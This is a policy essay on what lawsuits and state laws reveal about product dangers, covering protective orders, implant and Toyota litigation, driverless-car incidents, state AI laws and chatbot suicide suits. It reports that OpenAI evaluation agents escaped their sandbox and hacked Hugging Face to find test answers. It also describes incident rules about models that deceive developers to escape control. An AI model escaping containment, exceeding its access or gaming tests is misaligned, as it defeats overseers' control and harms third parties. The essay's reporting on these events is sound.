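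Engstrom and colleagues used machine learning to search the records of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases. When both sides asked for a protective order, judges granted about 96% of the requests. Of the 727 judges who had each ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 54% had never refused one. In a random sample of 300 approved orders, 68% did not mention good cause and only 17% gave a reason specific to the case. The researchers found little sign that judges had discussed the terms with the parties beforehand. *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (Endo, 2020) examined 100 proposed orders from January 2018 and also found that courts regularly approved too much secrecy.

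Such orders are less common than the famous scandals might suggest. The parties jointly requested such an order in 2.8% of federal civil cases filed between 2005 and 2012. But many cases never reach discovery. The share was 8.5% among cases filed in 2012 in which the defendant had answered the complaint. These figures exclude state courts, where the Meltons sued, and orders that one side opposed. Nobody knows how many of the orders concealed a danger and how many protected a trade secret or someone's medical records.

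Plaintiffs' lawyers often agree to secrecy because they get the documents sooner. Without a protective order, a company is more likely to contest each request, and the client may wait years for compensation. Lorna Schofield, a corporate lawyer who led a bar association task force on the subject, told CBS News that civil suits exist to settle private disputes and are "not designed to publicize all the ills in our society". If judges banned protective orders, plaintiffs might obtain fewer documents. But the study suggests that some parties can litigate without a protective order. When judges rejected a joint request outright, 40% of the cases never got one.

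Some states have tried to limit secrecy where public safety is at stake. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990 forbids judges to conceal public hazards and makes private agreements to conceal them unenforceable. A Texas court rule from the same year presumes that court records are open, including some unfiled discovery about public health or safety. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal version, but none has passed. Florida's law had been in force for ten years by the time of the Firestone recall, so having such a law is not enough. Somebody has to invoke it, and there may be nobody left in the case who wants to after the parties agree to secrecy.

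A narrower rule would let either side send evidence of a danger to the relevant regulator, even if a confidentiality order covered it. The company would still keep its trade secrets from competitors, and the plaintiff's lawyer would still get the documents quickly. NHTSA recommended in 2016 that these orders include such a clause, but it cannot make judges or litigants include one. Even with this rule, the lawyers in the Firestone cases might have stayed silent, because they feared what the agency would decide. McCallum therefore proposed that Congress also require plaintiffs' lawyers to report dangerous defects.

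Preemption ends secret settlements by ending the suits, but it doesn't open the company's files. The Los Angeles Times' *General Tire Accused of Deceiving U.S. in Probe* describes what a regulator can miss without discovery. NHTSA investigated General Tire over tread separation in 1993 and closed the case within months for lack of evidence. Lawsuits later turned up design reports and angry letters from a major distributor, whose tyres the company had quietly replaced by the thousands. NHTSA appeared to have asked for such documents and never received them. The company maintained that it had cooperated fully and that it replaced the tyres because of ride quality. By the time the documents emerged, it was too late for the agency to impose a penalty.

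### Breast implants and the missing studies

The best-known example of a false alarm is the claim that silicone breast implants caused connective-tissue disease, a group of illnesses that includes lupus and scleroderma. In December 1991, before anyone had published a large controlled study, a San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million against the manufacturer Dow Corning. The next month the FDA, which had received internal company documents from the litigation, asked manufacturers to suspend sales, and in April it restricted the implants to women in clinical studies. Dow Corning left the business and, facing thousands of suits, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

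Marcia Angell, then executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained in *Science on Trial* (1996) how sincere plaintiffs and doctors could be wrong. About 1% of American women had breast implants, and about 1% had a connective-tissue disease. If the two were unrelated, 1% of 1% would have both by chance, or 10,000 out of 100 million women. Each of them could truthfully tell a jury that she had fallen ill after getting implants. To find out whether implants raise the risk, researchers must compare women who have them with women who don't.

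Researchers at the Mayo Clinic published such a comparison in 1994. Five of 749 women with implants had developed a connective-tissue disease, the same rate as among women without them (ten of 1,498). With so few cases, though, the study could not rule out that implants nearly tripled the risk. Larger studies followed, and in 1998 a panel of scientists appointed by a federal judge found no good evidence of a link. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, agreed in 1999 after reviewing the research. But it found that implants often ruptured or caused painful hardening of the surrounding tissue, and that many women needed further surgery. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on general sale in 2006.

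The verdicts misled the public about the disease, and women who already had implants spent years fearing it. Litigation may also have slowed the research. The Mayo team's leader said her work had suffered because lawyers demanded so many of the team's records. But manufacturers had sold implants for almost thirty years without doing the studies that would have shown whether implants caused the disease. The alarm helped get those studies done, although the FDA deserves some credit because it had already demanded safety data in 1991.

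The FDA's response to the alarm was also drastic. The agency said it restricted the implants because manufacturers had not proved them safe, but many people took the restrictions as confirmation that the implants were dangerous. Neither the lawsuits nor the FDA found every real hazard at the time. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, which researchers later tied mainly to textured implants. The earlier suits had concentrated on other diseases.

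### Toyota's software

In the Toyota dispute, a government inquiry and an expert in a lawsuit examined similar software and reached different conclusions. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego when a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus and the car sped out of control. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals, but some drivers blamed the electronic throttle controls. NHTSA asked NASA to investigate, and in February 2011 NASA's engineers reported that they had found no electronic fault that could cause the dangerous accelerations. Data recorders from 58 crashed vehicles showed that more than half the drivers had not braked, which suggested that many had pressed the wrong pedal.

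NASA's engineers cautioned that they could not prove Toyota's software safe, because it was too complex to test completely. Michael Barr, a software expert working for plaintiffs, then spent well over a year studying the source code in a guarded room. In 2013 he testified in an Oklahoma trial over the crash of a 2005 Camry, which killed one woman and injured another, Jean Bookout. Barr said that one corrupted bit of memory could shut down part of the program and leave the throttle open, and that Toyota's safeguards would not reliably catch this. He also said NASA had wrongly believed that the memory could correct such errors. The jury awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and later settled hundreds of other cases.

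Barr had access to the code for longer than NASA did, and he found weaknesses that NASA's report had missed. But showing that a fault could happen does not prove that it caused a particular crash. This fault would have left no trace in the car, so the jury had to infer it. Outside engineers could not settle the disagreement because the code and Barr's full report of about 800 pages remained confidential. Plaintiffs' theories about electronics also drew attention away from the real mechanical faults. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation and admitted that it had misled the public about the floor mats and pedals.

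### Reports that publicity produces

Lawyers' advertising can distort the records that regulators use to look for danger. Suppose lawyers advertise for clients after spotting a cluster of medical device injuries in the FDA's database. A manufacturer that learns of an injury from one of those clients may have to report it to the FDA, and that report enlarges the cluster. Researchers call this stimulated reporting. News coverage has the same effect, and complaints about Toyotas surged after the 2009 recall. A rise in reports after publicity is therefore weak evidence that injuries have become more common, though individual reports may still be accurate and useful.

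Some lawyers have gone further and paid for the diagnoses. In 2005 Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined about 10,000 claims of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. A dozen doctors had diagnosed most of the plaintiffs. Many of the plaintiffs had earlier claimed to have asbestosis, a disease that rarely occurs with silicosis. Jack concluded that the diagnoses had been "manufactured for money". Anyone who had only counted the claims would have inferred an epidemic. The fraud came to light because defence lawyers could compel the doctors to produce their records and answer questions under oath.

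False alarms can also injure people. A 2016 review described 31 reports of patients who stopped taking the blood thinner rivaroxaban after seeing lawyers' advertisements about it. Most then had a stroke, and two died. One of the reviewers worked for the company that sold the drug, and the cases came from unverified reports of the kind critics distrust when lawyers use them.

### Viscusi's case against juries

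W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, argues that courts handle new and uncertain risks badly even when everyone involved is honest. His surveys in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2001) show that ordinary people overestimate how foreseeable an accident was once they know it has happened. They also tend to treat an uncertain risk as worse than a known risk of the same average size. For example, if an old drug harms two patients in every 100,000 and a new one is equally likely to harm one or three, the expected harm is the same, but a jury may punish the new drug's maker more severely.

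Viscusi also found that jurors may punish a company for studying a risk. In an experiment published in 2000, he asked nearly 500 jury-eligible people to set damages against a carmaker. They were harsher if the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the lives it would save, even when it had placed a high value on each life. This adds to Wagner's argument about chosen ignorance, since a company might avoid writing down a careful analysis as well as avoid testing.

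Surveys only partly resemble trials. Viscusi's participants answered short written questions alone, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. The judges he surveyed made fewer of these mistakes than the public did, and judges decide which experts a jury may hear. In a 2015 paper, Viscusi and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argued that the FDA is also too averse to uncertain risks when it reviews drugs. But an agency can order another study and revise its decision, while a jury must decide on the evidence it has.

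Viscusi's criticism applies to verdicts much more than to documents. The size of an award is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is, but an internal test that the product failed is equally informative whether the jury awards $10 million or nothing.

### When to trust what a suit finds

A lawsuit is most reliable when its own evidence can answer the question. Discovery can establish what a company's engineers knew and when. An expert can compare two ignition switches, and anyone with the same parts can repeat the test. But determining whether a product causes a common illness requires comparing illness rates among people outside the case who did and didn't use it. A single case can suggest a link, but a verdict should not count as proof until researchers have made that comparison.

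Both sides also need the money and access to challenge each other's experts, and the judge must be willing to exclude unsound methods. Even then, the case may settle before anyone has tested the evidence. At least the regulator must be able to see the underlying documents, and it needs staff who can investigate what they find. Goodyear's records led to a recall only after a judge had released them and NHTSA had collected failure rates for comparable tyres.

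A lawsuit over AI could reliably show that a developer's own tests had found its chatbot encouraging self-harm, but it could not by itself show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, since some of their many millions of users would have killed themselves anyway. If an expert examines a model under a protective order and blames a hidden flaw, the public will have trouble checking the finding, as it did with Toyota's code, unless the order lets a government laboratory repeat the analysis.

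## Do differing state and local rules teach anyone anything?

Differing state and local rules can let researchers compare groups of people in a way that a single lawsuit can't. If one state makes chatbot companies change their products and its neighbours do not, researchers can check whether fewer people come to harm in that state. Federal preemption would remove the difference in rules that makes this comparison possible.

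People who make this argument usually cite Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent from a Supreme Court decision that struck down an Oklahoma law banning the sale of ice without a state licence. Brandeis wrote that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Opponents of preemption still make this comparison. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) call the states the place to "test, iterate, compare, and contrast" rules that could later inform federal policy.

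### What an experiment needs

Differences between states teach something only if someone measures the same outcome in each state and compares the results, and someone with power acts on the comparison. Suppose one state requires chatbots to direct suicidal teenagers to a crisis line, and a neighbouring state has no such rule. In the first state, hospitals treated 60 in every 100,000 teenagers for self-harm in the year before the rule and 54 in the year after.

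| Teenagers treated for self-harm, per 100,000 | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| Neighbour without it | 58 | 56 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −4 |

These numbers are invented, but the method is a standard one that economists call difference-in-differences. The neighbour's fall of two suggests how far injuries would have fallen without the rule, so the method attributes the remaining four to the rule. The estimate is right only if injuries would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both states, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years. It also depends on hospitals counting injuries in both states. If the only figures came from reports the rule required, researchers would have none for the neighbour and could not make the estimate.

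### Why states may experiment too little

Susan Rose-Ackerman, a scholar of law and economics, doubted in 1980 that politicians would run many policy experiments. A governor who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, but if it works, other states can copy it without taking that risk. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first.

In a 2015 mathematical model by the economists Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, states that do experiment choose policies too unlike their neighbours' for the neighbours to learn much. A state does this deliberately, so that its neighbours have to run trials of their own. Callander and Harstad propose that the central government let states experiment and then impose a common policy. States would compete to have their own policy adopted, so they would choose policies that also suited others. In this model, preemption can improve learning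 if it comes after states have experimented.

The law professors Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken went further in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2022). They argue that most legislatures have little money or staff to design policy, so national networks of interest groups, activists and funders design much of it and promote their bills in states where they have allies. A legislature may then adopt a bill because its allies support it, regardless of the results in the last state that tried it.

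### Motorcycle helmets and car exhausts

Differences between states have still settled some questions. In the late 1960s the federal government began threatening to withhold highway money from states that did not make motorcyclists wear helmets, and by 1975 nearly all states required them. After Congress withdrew the threat in 1976, 26 states repealed or weakened their laws within a few years, while others kept theirs. Watson, Zador and Wilks reported in 1980 that deaths in the states that changed their laws were about 38% higher than expected without the change. Critics replied that people might also have been riding more, but later repeals in other states let researchers check again, and deaths generally rose after those too.

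The comparison was possible because Congress stopped imposing a uniform policy just as the federal government began recording every fatal crash in the same way nationwide. Without those records, the states' choices would have been much harder to evaluate. But the evidence has had limited influence on legislators. Fewer than twenty states require all riders to wear helmets today, partly because many people who accept the figures think riders should decide for themselves.

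California's rules on car exhaust had more influence. The state set the country's first limits in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. In Fu and Phillips-Robins's account (*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025), manufacturers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits, the industry asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California seek a waiver to keep stricter ones. The industry had learned that it could accept two standards, but not more.

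Separate car-emission rules for California let officials try a technology in one large market before requiring it everywhere. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency postponed tight national limits and set stricter interim ones for California, so that manufacturers would introduce catalytic converters there first. Separate rules also limited the effect of some mistakes. In 1990 California ordered large manufacturers to make 2% of their 1998 cars emission-free, but dropped that target in 1996 because batteries were not ready. Most of the country had never adopted it. California still needs federal consent to set its own rules, and in 2025 Congress revoked the waivers behind its latest electric-vehicle rules.

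### Driverless cars in San Francisco

California lets state agencies, not cities, license driverless cars, so San Francisco could not keep them off its streets. But by August 2023, the city's fire department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its crews' way, for example by blocking fire engines or entering emergency scenes. Federal rules required companies to report crashes, so a car that delayed a fire engine without touching it would not have appeared in the federal records.

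Despite the log, the California Public Utilities Commission voted on 10 August 2023 to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, charge for rides across the city at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. The log had a real weakness as evidence because it included no matching count of human drivers who blocked fire crews. But it recorded a danger that neither the state nor the federal government was measuring, and a city needs no regulatory power to do that. A federal law that barred cities from regulating AI would still let them keep such logs, unless it also stopped them from collecting information.

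On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said the company had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that its officials had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that employees had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators.

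The Cruise case supports having more than one regulator. California found out because another agency had information it lacked, and the state could act at once because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Neither advantage came from comparing states with different rules.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The pause may well have been sensible, but it removed the chance to compare freeways in California with those elsewhere. Some questions about driverless cars can be answered without differing laws. For example, Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable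 human drivers had.

### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to produce figures that anyone could compare. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it a "first-in-the-nation" measure. Employers that use automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

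Enforcement began in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues then had 155 student investigators search for the audits of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking it, and an outsider can't tell which. The published audits are also a poor sample, since an employer with a bad ratio has a strong incentive to decide that it is exempt.

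The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, warns businesses to expect more aggressive action from the department under a new commissioner, with more money and staff.

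So far, people have learned more from the law about how to write an audit rule than about bias in hiring. The next city to write one would know to require a filing from every employer that uses such software, including those that think they are exempt. It would also know not to rely on complaints, because applicants rarely find out that software rejected them.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

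Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have made developers and users of AI take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. It also required assessments of the risk of bias. Supporters of preemption often cite it as an example of a burdensome state law.

No company has ever had to comply with Colorado's original AI Act. Legislators moved its starting date from February to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI sued in April, and on 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination and focuses on notices, documentation and consumers' rights. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that this version starts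 on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October, and enforcement was still suspended that month (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

Other states did react to Colorado. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the law came out of a multistate working group, much as Tyler and Gerken would predict, and that several legislatures considered something similar. Virginia's governor vetoed one such bill, and Texas narrowed another until little of the original remained. There were no results to study, so these politicians were responding to objections and to Polis's own doubts. No one yet knows whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination, or at what cost.

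### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has the more modest aim of producing evidence. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early on AI, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The evidence from SB 53 is supposed to ease that dilemma.

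The published frameworks have already let outsiders check whether a company keeps its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was about more than a voluntary policy because OpenAI had a legal duty to follow its published framework.

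Incident reporting has worked less well. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, combined figures each year (McGuireWoods, 2025). The first are due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the public hasn't seen any figures yet.

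The reporting duty had its first serious test in July 2026. During an internal OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the evaluation's answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned of it because Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI then acknowledged its part. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

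New York and Illinois also have frontier-model laws, but neither would clearly have done better. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four types require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI breach arguably met some of these conditions. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often could not tell whether an incident meets all of them before receiving the report.

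The states' bills were less alike at first, and in July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that they still differed in important ways. New York's bill, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. It would also have required developers to report incidents such as a model acting on its own without a user's request or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event showed an increased risk of serious harm. That wording would have been more likely to cover the breach. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after the legislature had agreed to amend it, and the final law uses California's definition.

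State rules still differ in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California gives them 15 days, and that only Illinois requires outside audits. Comparing the states may eventually show whether a short deadline produces hurried reports, or whether auditors find problems that developers had left out. But it can't provide information about incidents that no state requires anyone to report.

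California at least found the gap in its law and began to repair it within months. In August OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until the governor signed it, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November a state report recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes these as updates to a law in force for less than a year. The state learned something useful, but from a single bad event rather than from comparing different rules.

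### The case against a patchwork

Differing rules also cost money. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* quotes Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, who argues that a patchwork of state laws would impose "substantial costs" without protecting consumers. Large companies can afford lawyers in every state, so the burden would fall hardest on start-ups. Sanders and Schneier reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have long coped with local rules, and that the largest AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. Their reply is convincing for the largest companies but less so for a start-up with ten employees.

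State AI laws also vary less than their number suggests. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen dealt with political advertising. On frontier models, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. OpenAI encourages this convergence under the name "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. When states copy each other's wording, compliance gets cheaper, but comparing the states becomes less informative.

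Another worry is that one large state will end up setting the rules for the whole country. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress should step in only if the state's rule is an outlier, has real flaws and is likely to become the national standard in practice. They give the example of Vermont, which began requiring labels on genetically modified food in 2016. Scientists broadly agreed that such food was safe, and many people expected the labels to frighten shoppers. Less than a month after the requirement took effect, Congress and President Obama replaced it with a much weaker federal one.

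Yet the labels seem to have reassured people in Vermont. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys of Vermonters with surveys of people elsewhere, before and after the labels appeared, and reported in 2018 that opposition to genetically modified food had fallen by 19% in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. Vermont's brief experiment could help to answer a question both sides had been arguing about, but Congress acted before the results were known.

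In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, published in the online journal Lawfare, Kevin Frazier (2025) argues that many state "experiments" aren't experiments, because they lack a hypothesis, a plan for collecting data and an expiry date, and that laws are hard to repeal once they exist. He also objects that the effects of some state laws can't be confined to one state. A pig farmer can raise some animals to California's standards and the rest differently, which helped California's pork law survive a Supreme Court challenge, but a developer does not train a separate model for each state. Frazier would therefore leave the regulation of model development to the federal government, let states govern how schools, hospitals, police and businesses use AI, and have a federal clearinghouse collect and compare the states' results.

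Rules on local use do suit comparison better. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung 2026) describes an ordinance in Portland, Oregon, that restricts private businesses' use of facial recognition in places open to the public. Shops in Seattle can still use it, so a researcher could compare thefts or mistaken accusations in the two cities. But being local isn't enough by Frazier's own standards. Local Law 144 and Colorado's act both deal largely with local decisions, and they have produced very little usable data, because Local Law 144 lets employers exempt themselves and Colorado's act never took effect. SB 53, which regulates developers whose models people use everywhere, has produced more. Frazier himself commends its requirement that the state regularly reassess the law's definitions.

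### When a rule reaches everyone at once

Frazier is right that the ordinary comparison between states doesn't work for rules on model development. Suppose the developer in the chatbot example had met the state's requirement by retraining its model for all its users. Self-harm would then have fallen by six per 100,000 in the neighbouring state as well, from 58 to 52. Subtracting one fall from the other would give an estimated effect of zero, although the rule had worked in both states. The estimate would also be zero if the rule had harmed people equally in both states.

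Researchers could still make weaker comparisons. They could compare the same developers before and after a rule, but models change so much from year to year that the rule's effect would be hard to isolate. They could compare developers that a law covers with those below its threshold, but only a few companies are near the frontier, and the smaller ones differ from them in many other ways. They could also compare countries if a developer releases a model later, or with different safeguards, in some of them.

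State rules on development can therefore teach mainly through what they force companies to disclose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Learning from a disclosure doesn't require a comparison group. If one state receives an account of how a model escaped its test environment, the lesson applies wherever people use the model, as long as the state can pass it on. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so a warning sent to an Illinois agency might never reach anyone outside it.

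By the same reasoning, it is useful for states to define incidents differently, because three states with one definition will all miss the same incidents. If New York had kept its earlier wording, the OpenAI breach would have tested both versions, and at least one government might have received a report. A federal definition that replaced all three would have to cover every important kind of incident by itself. The FRONTIER Act would displace these developer rules but leave cities and states free to regulate local use. It would therefore preserve most opportunities for real experiments but remove the extra chances to catch an unreported danger. California's history with car exhausts suggests a compromise in which Congress sets a national reporting rule and lets one state apply for permission to require more information. Developers would face two sets of questions instead of fifty, and officials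 could see what the national rule had left out.

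## What have lawsuits over AI revealed so far?

An injured person can sue an AI company without waiting for a state to define an incident, and people began doing so before the first frontier-model laws took effect. In the most informative suit, over a Tesla crash, the jury saw the car's internal data. The best-known chatbot suits have revealed much less, because some settled before trial and most of the others are at an early stage.

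Much of what people know about these cases comes from complaints, which contain only what the plaintiffs' lawyers believe and hope to prove. When a judge decides whether to dismiss a suit, the allegations count as true, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) noted in its ruling on the first major chatbot case. A refusal to dismiss is therefore not a finding that the chatbot harmed anyone. Documents and sworn testimony are better evidence, although the two sides may still disagree about what they mean.

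### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users chat with invented characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She told senators in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) that her son asked one chatbot what it would think if he came home to it right away, and that it replied, "Please do, my sweet king," minutes before she found him.

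The danger was partly known before Garcia's suit. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided for weeks in a chatbot on another app. But Garcia's suit attracted far more attention, and other families soon brought similar claims.

Through her suit, Garcia also learned that her son had made other statements in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers read them and mentioned them in court filings, but she could not read them herself because the company claimed that the messages were trade secrets. Little else from the company's files became public.

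In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to CNN's Duffy. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. No jury heard what the company's staff had known about the risks to teenagers.

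Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, before the settlement and without a court order. By then the company faced several suits, a federal inquiry and pressure from legislators, so the change can't be attributed to Garcia's case alone. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, which will make it harder for other families to obtain its records.

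### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine learned what ChatGPT had written to their 16-year-old son, Adam, from his phone, without needing discovery. After he died by suicide in April 2025, they found long conversations in which he had discussed his plans, The Public's Radio reports. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as his "suicide coach" (Tech Policy Press).

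In these cases, unlike suits over cars or medical implants, the user often has a word-for-word record of what the product did. The Raines could have given Adam's conversations to a newspaper even if federal law had barred their suit. Discovery matters more when a family can't open the account. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. He had posted some of the conversations online, but OpenAI had declined to give the estate the rest.

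After the Raines sued, OpenAI published information that was not in Adam's logs. On the day of the suit, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered roughly 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week. No plaintiff could have worked out that number from one family's records, though it does not show whether ChatGPT made any of those people better or worse. OpenAI published both voluntarily. The suit probably prompted the admission about long conversations. It is harder to say what prompted the October estimate, because the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating chatbot companies in September, as Insurance Journal reported, and Matthew Raine had testified to the Senate.

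In November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT. The company filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check the passages each side quoted against the rest. The Raines' suit has no reported verdict or settlement.

Many more plaintiffs have sued OpenAI since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints from two days in October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. Florida had already sued in June, so courts in nine states may now consider similar claims. Many of the private suits in California are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, which should let plaintiffs share the work of discovery. The alleged harms also vary more than before.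 Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medicine. The claims in all these suits are so far only allegations.

The state suits draw heavily on information that was already public, including whistleblowers' statements and OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Iowa makes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. If the suits reach discovery, state lawyers could ask for test records that OpenAI did not have to send to California under SB 53. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, which is closer to a consumer-protection claim than a tort claim, so a federal law that preserved only injury suits might block these cases.

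### The data Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

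Within moments the car had sent Tesla a file, called a snapshot, that recorded what its cameras had detected. Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and from May 2023 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the crash data. Tesla repeatedly told them that it did not have the snapshot. In August 2024 they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart, examined a copy of the computers' data. Within minutes he found the crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

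The hacker used the data to make a video of what the car had detected, and the plaintiffs showed it to the jury. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, but planned a path straight through the place where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video helped the company because it showed McGee could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

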